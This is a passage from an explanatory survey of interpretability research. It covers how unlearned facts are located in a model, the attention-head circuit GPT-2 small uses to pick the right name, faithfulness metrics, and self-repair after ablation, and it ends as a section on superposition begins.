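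*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It compared unlearning biological facts, which depend mainly on MLPs, with unlearning a pattern-copying skill, which depends mainly on attention. The MLP circuits stayed largely in place as training continued, but the attention circuits moved, so a location measured before unlearning began could soon be out of date.

All these studies lack an independent record of where the model stored the knowledge, so comparing one localisation method with another shows only whether the two agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They further trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5 per cent of the eligible weights, scattered at random through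 the network. When the model trained on a person's details, only the weights assigned to that person's group could change.

Boglioni and colleagues then used existing unlearning methods to remove the details of some of the people from the models. The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they targeted weights very imprecisely, and attacks could bring the details back. Evaluating only the outputs had therefore missed the difference between hiding a fact and removing it. When the researchers restricted a simple gradient-based method to the correct weights, it erased the details well and resisted the attacks.

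This experiment shows that a known location is useful, but facts in ordinary models may not have one. Normal training doesn't confine a person's details to 5 per cent of the weights, and the same weights may be used for many other facts. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested the effect of such sharing by changing only the model and keeping the data and unlearning algorithms fixed. With all three algorithms, models with more separate representations could forget the target knowledge with less damage to their other knowledge.

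## Choosing the right name: the attention heads behind one GPT-2 behaviour

Researchers have traced some narrow skills to a short list of components, although a fact may have no single location in a model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", because John is the one giving. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

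Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The circuit has become the standard test case for circuit-finding methods, so other researchers have examined its faults unusually closely.

### Seven groups of heads

The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues sorted its heads into seven groups.

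| Group | Heads | Position where they write | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2 | "went" | Copy information about "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | "to" | Read the signal at the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
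| Name mover heads | 3 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | "to" | Matter more once the name movers are gone |

Induction heads, which are common in language models, usually help continue a repeated sequence. After a second "John", such a head finds the word that followed the first and makes it more likely to come next. In this circuit, the same match signals that "John" is a repeat.

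The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass on two pieces of information, which name is repeated and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fitted a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and the name variable is 0 when the signal comes from an unrelated name. Position matters more than the name itself. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

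Wang and colleagues also tested whether the name movers copy names in general. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The circuit contains no MLPs, although the model needs them. Removing every MLP after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads explain how information about names moves through the sentence, but not everything the model does with it.

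### Path patching: isolating one route

Patching a whole head can't show which later heads depend on it, because all later components read the altered stream. Head A may affect the output only through head B, or directly while B amplifies the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these arrangements look identical under ordinary patching.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell them apart. It requires a second prompt from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". To test the route from L8H6 (head 6 in layer 8, counting both from 0) to the name mover L9H9, a researcher takes these steps:

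1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, replacing L8H6's output with its value from the three-name prompt. Hold all the other heads at their original values, but let the MLPs compute as usual. Record the input that would now reach L9H9.
3. Run the original prompt once more, giving L9H9 the recorded input. Let everything after it respond normally, and note the change in the logit difference.

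Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through a third head. A head compares a query, computed at the position it writes to, with a key at each position it could read from, and copies a value from the positions that match. Path patching can narrow the test further by altering only one of these three inputs. The receiver can also be the final residual stream, in which case the result is the sending head's direct contribution plus anything that passes through MLPs.

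Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found the five heads with the largest direct effects, three that raised the right name's score and two that lowered it. Four S-inhibition heads strongly affected the queries of the name movers. The values of those four heads depended on duplicate token and induction heads, and the keys of the induction heads depended on the previous token heads.

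### The heads that appeared after a knockout

Most groups contain several heads with similar functions, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They removed the three they had found all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching in the damaged model. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main direct contributors. They selected the eight that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect above 2 per cent, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four closely resembled name movers. Of the others, two attended equally to both names, one mainly to the first "John", and one to the second.

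After the knockout, the negative head L11H10 lowered the right name's score less than before, and the other negative head, L10H7, began to raise it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains that these two heads lower the score of a word from the prompt that the model is already predicting. A weaker prediction of "Mary" therefore gives them less to suppress. L11H10 also suppresses the name more when L10H7 is missing. Part of the recovery after the knockout thus came from weaker suppression, not from substitute heads.

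### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and let F(C) be the average logit difference of the circuit C when every head outside it is mean-ablated. Mean-ablating a head replaces its output with its average output over prompts that have the same grammar but contain three different names.

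Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the model:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's 3.56. But a faithful circuit can still omit a lot. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either is enough on its own, a circuit with only one copy has a gap of zero.

Completeness exposes the missing copy by removing the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model:

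incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The score should be small for every K. In the two-copy example, removing the known copy empties the circuit, but the model still works. There are too many sets to test them all. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups, but a search for the worst sets found scores as high as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and they could not identify what the circuit was missing.

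Minimality asks whether each head v is needed. There must be some set K for which removing v as well makes a difference:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Removing all four S-inhibition heads leaves a logit difference of 0.24. Putting L8H10 back raises it to 1.01, so L8H10's score is the increase, 0.77. Every head scored at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference, though some backup heads were barely above that threshold.

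Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, although it omits heads the model uses. Leaving out the negative heads probably explains much of this, since removing them from the full circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, above the model's. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness tests with random sets and whole groups of heads, but the search for the worst sets found similarly large scores for both circuits.

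### What noising and denoising credit to each head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues re-examined the circuit in 2026 using 1,000 pairs of prompts, each made up of a sentence and a three-name prompt. They tested every head by denoising, which measures the pure indirect effect, and by noising, which measures that effect plus the interaction.

| Head | Group | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
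|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
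| L10H7 | Negative | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Copying L9H9's output into the run with three other names raises "Mary" relative to "John" by 2.575. In the original run, however, other heads also promote "Mary" and the negative heads respond to the prediction, so losing L9H9 lowers "Mary" relative to "John" by only 0.294. L9H6 also copies the right name, but under noising it ranks even lower than L9H9, among the three most harmful heads in the model. The four backup heads that resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising.

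Ranking by denoising instead misses most of the early heads. Of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, only L5H5 reaches the top 26, whereas ranking by noising puts all nine there. These heads work by steering the name movers' attention, but the three-name prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy wherever they attend.

The results also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. When the corrupted prompt had the same two names swapped, noising and denoising nearly agreed, but noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26. This is probably because swapping the names leaves the repeated name in the same position, so the position signal doesn't change. Agreement between the two methods therefore doesn't guarantee that they have found the whole mechanism.

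The reanalysis also complicates the idea of a backup head. If a head stands in for the name movers, its noising effect should grow once they are removed. For three of the four backups that resemble name movers, the effect hardly changed. The effect of L10H2, which attends equally to both names, rose from +0.05 to +0.31, and that of L11H2 went from −0.36 to +0.24. The largest change was in a negative head, L10H7, whose effect went from −1.25 to +0.27. The backup results don't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, who selected the backups by their direct effects and mean-ablated the name movers, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects and took replacement values from individual prompts.

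### Why removing every head does less harm than removing the circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then patched whole groups of heads at every position, using the three-name prompts as the source:

| Heads removed | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing every attention head does less damage than removing only the circuit. When only the circuit is missing, the other 118 heads still process the original sentence and push the answer towards "John". Removing them as well eliminates this push and raises the logit difference by about 1.08. The model then has no basis for choosing between Mary and John, because only attention heads move information between positions, and without them no information about either name can reach the last word.

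The same 118 heads help when the circuit is present, since removing them then causes a drop of 1.44. The sign of their effect therefore depends on whether the circuit is present. The difference between their effects in the two cases, −2.52, is the interaction between the two groups, and 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 gives the total of 3.68, apart from rounding. The pattern held for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) had reported something similar from removing individual connections between components, both for this circuit and for one that completes a range of years.

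These figures make it hard to say how much of the behaviour the circuit explains. If we take 3.68 as the whole effect, the circuit's necessity is 4.75 / 3.68, or 129 per cent, and its sufficiency is (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68, or 61 per cent. The two scores differ so much because they are measured with the rest of the network in different states.

### How much the scores depend on the method

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87 per cent is also the result of one particular procedure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit while varying three choices:

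- whether to ablate whole heads or the connections between them (edges)
- whether to use average values or values from another prompt
- whether to ablate a circuit head at the positions where it has no assigned role

The score ranged from below 0 to above 100 per cent depending on these choices. Ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating heads, and ablating at every position gave lower ones. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at specific positions, so testing it in that form matches their claim most closely. In that test, the median score was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

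The circuit's score, which is its logit difference as a percentage of the model's, also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Dividing the averages gives 2.5 / 3, or 83 per cent. Averaging the two percentages gives (200 + 60) / 2, or 130 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the average can be good even if the circuit does not behave like the model on many prompts.

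Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation helps define the task. Zero ablation removes everything a head supplies, so the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation preserves that information and tests only the choice between names. This explains only part of the disagreement, since there is no obvious reason to prefer one order of averaging.

Stability also matters when an algorithm finds the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small and found that their standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With attribution patching applied to edges, it often exceeded the mean. They then ran the search for a circuit on 100 resampled versions of each data set and compared the results by their overlap:

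overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

When the algorithm worked from resampled data, the overlap between circuits averaged 0.561 across three tasks and three models. Two circuits of 100 edges each would have this overlap if they shared about 72 edges. The overlap was higher for paraphrased prompts (0.799) and newly generated data sets (0.790). Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

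Changing the algorithm's settings could reduce the overlap much further. On the name task in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, one setting produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.071. However, the circuits in that comparison had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on about 70 per cent of prompts or more. They may have differed so much because none of them was a good circuit. Méloux and colleagues also counted all edges equally, so a stable core surrounded by changing minor edges would get a low score.

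### Circuits that do better than the model

Leaving out harmful components can improve a circuit's performance, but it makes the circuit a worse explanation of the model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports an extreme case, a circuit for temporarily ambiguous sentences with a logit difference 3.48 times that of the model. The circuit probably lacked many features that favour the other reading.

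The isolated name circuit also behaves differently from the full model on prompts designed to mislead the model. Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to construct such prompts, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. Both names then occur twice, and the model preferred the wrong one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. This supports their claim that the model relies on detecting repetition. But *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the isolated circuit did much better than the full model on prompts of this type. Head L8H6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the last "John" in the full model, but attends mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit, and so continues to suppress the wrong answer.

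Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the circuit on ordinary prompts and separately scored the sentences the model got wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.956 and agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the sentences the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the model's errors. It gave the right name for the other errors, so it could not explain why the model had failed on them. The model makes errors on under 1 per cent of sentences in this task, so they barely affect an average score.

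The missing information was in heads outside the circuit. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and position, then tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new sentences, including 225 on which the model made errors. The share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit therefore accounts well for GPT-2 small's correct answers but poorly for its errors.

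### An unusually modular case

A faithful circuit may not be the only one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a search to find a second set of edges in GPT-2 that avoided the first. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. With either set intact and all other edges set to zero, the model chose the right name every time. Removing either set reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, close to guessing, even though most of the other set was still in place, so the two are not simply spare copies of each other. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many. A more cautious reading is that an optimiser choosing among tens of thousands of edges can assemble subnetworks that solve the task alone, whether or not the intact model uses them in that way.

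The 26-head circuit has better support than most, because Wang and colleagues tested what its groups of heads do as well as whether the circuit works. The reanalysis adds to this support. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with an early head had negative interactions, as expected if the S-inhibition heads rely on information from the early ones. All eight pairings with a negative head had positive interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these signs only because the groups have distinct functions, which earlier research had established. Where functions are spread across many components, an interaction between two heads would reflect several relationships at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore warn against assuming the same modularity in other models and tasks.

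The task encourages modularity because it has two candidate answers, a fixed sentence structure and a one-line rule. Some of the heads are less specialised than their names imply. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the most important heads in GPT-2 medium for choosing a name with those for naming the colour of an object in a list, and found that the tasks shared 25 of 32. The overlap is encouraging for generalisation across tasks, but it also means a "name mover" may simply be a head that copies words from the prompt.

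Evidence that other models use the same circuit is mixed. Negative heads similar to those in GPT-2 small also occur in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in the Pythia models. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium and again found a small set of heads with direct effects on the answer, but not all of these attended to the two names. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 370-million-parameter Mamba model that has no attention heads and solves the task differently. The model shifts each name one position forward and does the key processing in its 39th layer. The circuit in GPT-2 small shows that components in larger models could back up, oppose or depend on one another in ways that single ablations miss, but researchers would have to identify the groups of heads again for each model.

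## Removing a layer while later layers compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, changes in later heads offset most of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a larger model on a different task, factual recall. They named it after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

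### Ablating one layer at a time

McGrath and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last position of each prompt, they measured how much each attention and MLP block contributed directly to the logit of the model's top prediction. They also measured how much that logit fell when they replaced the block's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

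An ablation should do at least as much damage as the direct contribution suggests, because it removes that contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need. For most prompts and layers, it did less. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the later blocks' direct contributions again after each ablation and added up the changes:

compensation = Σ (direct contribution after the ablation − direct contribution before it), summed over all later blocks

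Suppose an attention block contributes 2.0 to the logit. Ablating it raises a later attention block's contribution from 0.5 to 1.1 and the late MLPs' combined contribution from −1.5 to −0.7. These changes add 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 to the logit, so it falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0. In this invented example, the later layers restore 70 per cent of the lost contribution, which is about the share McGrath and colleagues found for middle layers.

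Both kinds of change occurred in the real model. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention block made the attention block in layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. Many late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top prediction, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Attention blocks provided more of the compensation for early ablations, while MLPs provided nearly all of it when the ablated block was in layer 23 of 32. Compensation also followed the lost contribution most closely at layer 23, where a straight line accounted for 92 per cent of the variance. The most regular compensation therefore came almost entirely from MLPs that suppressed the top prediction less.

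Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't rely too much on any of them. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. It is unclear why models develop self-repair, since a model in ordinary use never loses a layer. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate such losses, but they did not test this.

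### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer of attention is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one head at a time from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models running on The Pile, a large collection of varied text. They defined the quantity of interest as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

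If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every family of models, but the amount varied greatly from head to head and from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Some heads with large direct contributions showed no clear relation between the contribution and the effect of removing the head. Averages over many prompts, such as the 70 per cent above, hide this variation.

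Rushing and Nanda found two mechanisms. One is layer normalisation, which divides the final stream by a number S proportional to its length before the last matrix computes the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If nothing except the normalisation comes after the head, the result is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

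With S/S′ = 1.02, an original logit of 15 and a lost contribution of 0.5, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalisation has offset more than half the loss, although no later component has compensated. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

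Rescaling matters less when researchers measure a logit difference, because it enlarges both logits. At a ratio of 1.02, it adds only 0.07 to a difference of 3.56, the average for GPT-2 small on the name task. The type of ablation affects how often the stream shrinks. For one head in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, it shrank on about 91 per cent of the tokens tested with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

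In the other mechanism, later neurons cancel part of what an earlier component has written. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, their net effect is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In over 40 per cent of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's contribution. The neurons responsible changed with the prompt. In a similar test on a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

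Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. They also discuss a more speculative idea, that many layers do similar work, each reducing the error that remains in the prediction. A later head would then do a task that an earlier one had left undone. As evidence, they report that backup heads in GPT-2 small began copying names when given the stream that the name movers normally receive. But induction heads and previous token heads did not seem to be repaired, so the idea can't apply to every component.

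### Opposition and backup

A neuron that cancels a head's output is active before any ablation, while a backup component starts contributing only when something is missing. McGrath and colleagues distinguish the two in a toy model and call only the second self-repair. A single ablation can't distinguish them, as two example networks show. In both, component A contributes 4 to the output. In the first, component B always contributes −0.75 times A's current value, and the rest of the network adds 3. In the second, B contributes 3 if A falls below 1 and otherwise nothing, and the rest adds nothing. Setting A to zero lowers the output from 4 to 3 in both networks.

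| Measurement | B opposes A | B is a backup for A |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the intact network | 4 | 4 |
| Output without A | 3 | 3 |
| Self-repair after removing A | 3 | 3 |
| B's contribution in the intact network | −3 | 0 |
| Output with A at half strength | 3.5 | 2 |
| Output without B | 7 | 4 |
| Output without A and B | 3 | 0 |

If B opposes A, B cancels three quarters of what A adds, so the drop from 4 to 3 accurately measures A's net effect, and A's direct contribution of 4 overstates its importance. If B is a backup, A supplies the whole output of the intact network, and the drop understates A's contribution. To disable the behaviour in this second network, a researcher would have to remove both components. In the first network, removing B as well as A has no further effect.

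### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested partial ablations like the one in the row with A at half strength. They changed a component's signal by varying amounts and recorded how later components responded. They argue that self-repair has a single explanation after all, namely that the later components were already coupled to the ablated one.

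They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the answer. Setting a core neuron to the value v gives a dose of

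λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where a is the neuron's activity on the current statement, a′ is its activity on the partner, and m is the midpoint between them. The unaltered neuron is at λ = 1. At λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value.

Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation on the true statement gives λ = 2(4 − 0) / (2 − 6) = −2. This removes the signal and also pushes the neuron past its value for the false statement. On the false statement, the same ablation gives λ = +2, which doubles the signal for "false". Mean ablation gives a λ close to 0 on average if the data set is balanced, but λ can be far from 0 for a pair of statements on which the neuron's activity differs only slightly. The researcher doesn't choose λ directly in any of the standard ablations,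 because it depends on the data.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of 81 later directions, each a fixed vector through which a neuron, or part of an attention head or MLP, writes to the stream. E is the amount by which the correct answer's lead falls when the direction's activity is replaced with its activity on the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose there too. A positive E supports the correct answer, and a negative E opposes it. They fitted

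E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ gives the strength and sign of the core's influence through that direction. The constant, "own", is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal. One neuron in the last layer of the Mistral model has an own value of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398:

| Dose λ | State of the core | Fitted contribution E |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Unaltered | −0.791 |
| +0.5 | Half the signal | −0.592 |
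| 0 | No signal | −0.393 |
| −0.5 | Half the opposite signal | −0.194 |
| −1 | The partner's value | +0.005 |

The whole line shows that the neuron worked against the correct answer from the start, and that this effect weakened in proportion to the core's signal. A researcher who compared only the first and third rows would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.4 after the ablation and might wrongly conclude that it was compensating.

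Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for 16, which they call relays. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5, where R² ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than using the average.

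They also tested the account on the name circuit in GPT-2 small, using two name movers as the core. Ten heads of the circuit lie in later layers, where a change to the core can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.886, for the negative head L10H7, and the next steepest was −0.127, for a backup head. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, the negative head L11H10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues altered L10H7 along with the core. Much of the core's influence on L11H10 had apparently passed through L10H7.

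### How far the dose account reaches

The test doses lay between doses used in the fit, so the results show that the response is smooth but not that it is a straight line. A curve with a quadratic term predicted the same points better, though it hardly changed the slopes. Beyond λ = −1 the response levels off and the law fails for most directions. This limits how far the law applies to older ablation studies, because many ablations fall outside the range |λ| ≤ 1. Even mean ablation fell outside it on 40 per cent of prompt pairs for one of the two name movers.

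The main experiments also cover only one task, with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for components in general. Every dose within the range keeps the core's activity between its values on the two statements, so the experiment can't detect a backup that responds only when the core's output is removed entirely, as in zero ablation.

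The results are strong evidence against a sudden switch in most of the directions tested, but they don't show that every compensating component was working against the correct answer beforehand. One direction in a Mistral attention head has an own value of +0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it contributes +0.219 in the unaltered model and +0.385 at λ = −1. It supports the correct answer throughout, and more strongly as the core's signal weakens. A negative slope can therefore reflect gradual backup rather than the opposition that the word "counterweight" implies.

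Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation in the directions Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because deleting a neuron's value usually shortens the stream, while replacing it with a value from another statement doesn't necessarily do so.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that components oppose one another in undamaged models. On ordinary text, in five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the stream. Scaling the earlier layer's output up or down made the opposition grow or shrink almost in proportion. Removing that output entirely caused some layers to add to the direction they normally opposed, so opposition and backup can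 occur in the same layer. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain self-repair there.

### Measuring opposition and backup separately

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the compensation on the name task into parts. They removed heads that copy the right name and calculated

fall in logit difference = lost direct contribution − release − backup − normalisation

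Release is the reduction in suppression by heads already known to lower the predicted name's score. Backup is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 of compensation. Release supplied 0.32 of this, backup 0.51, and normalisation the rest. The suppressing heads had lowered the logit difference by only 0.41 in the intact model, so they could not have supplied the full 0.97. But the backup figure may include reduced opposition from components that Gupta and colleagues did not classify as suppressors, so it is not a measure of components switching on.

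They also tested what each group of heads was responding to. When they removed the name-copying heads' output only from the input of the selected backup heads, the backup heads no longer increased their contribution, so these heads must have been responding to other changes in the network. The suppressing heads did respond to the same change in their own direct input, as the dose account would predict.

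The amount of compensation depended on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, removing enough heads from each to take away about 0.8 of direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation while holding selected later heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not compensate. Three of the models show the range:

| Pythia model (parameters) | Lost direct contribution | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held |
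|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model recovered completely and did slightly better than before the removal, mainly because its suppressing heads suppressed less. In the largest model, most of the damage remained, although its backup heads still helped. When both groups of heads were held fixed, the fall in the two larger models was greater than the direct contribution lost, presumably because other later components had also been relying on the removed heads.

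These figures come only from templated sentences about names, but they make it risky to assume that a large model will tolerate an ablation as well as a small one. They also suggest a practical way for researchers to measure an ablation without self-repair, by holding later components at their original outputs, though the result depends on which components they hold. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* found self-repair in an image model too, where it depended on what the removed block had computed and not on the size of the disturbance.

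### When the direct contribution misleads

Most of these studies detect self-repair using direct logit attribution, which measures a component's direct contribution by treating whatever it writes to the stream as if it reached the final matrix unchanged. If a later component cancels that output, the method assigns a large positive contribution to one and a large negative one to the other, even when the two together have almost no effect.

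*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in a small four-layer transformer. Six heads in the third layer remove about 90 per cent of what one head in the first layer writes to the stream. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from these six heads, most of the removal stopped, so the six heads were responding to that output and not writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

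They then wrote four prompts on which the first head appeared to help with the answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the head contributed substantially to "bottom" over "top". But its measured contribution stayed the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so the head was not using the sentence to choose between the words. Its output happened to point towards "bottom" whatever the text, and later heads removed most of that output. Four other heads with large measured contributions did change when their inputs changed, as we would expect of heads that use the prompt.

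Direct logit attribution commonly makes the opposite error in early layers, understating their importance. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating these layers had large effects on the output although their direct contributions were close to zero, because later layers use the information that early layers add. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that reliance on direct logit attribution also explains why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. They instead measured each direction's effect through all later components. Janiak and colleagues recommend combining direct logit attribution with activation patching, and testing prompts with different correct answers. A head that raises the logit for "bottom" on every prompt will then support the right answer on some prompts and a wrong one on others, so its apparent contribution will average out.

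## Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

Most of the experiments so far altered heads, layers or neurons, which are units built into a network's design. In a distributed representation, however, concepts correspond to features rather than to single neurons. Activity and effect can differ for features too, and a feature that is active whenever a concept appears in the text is often not the one that makes the model write about that concept.

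### More concepts than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks can store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The arrows for "dog", "red" and "Paris" in the earlier example form the triangle, each 120 degrees from the next.

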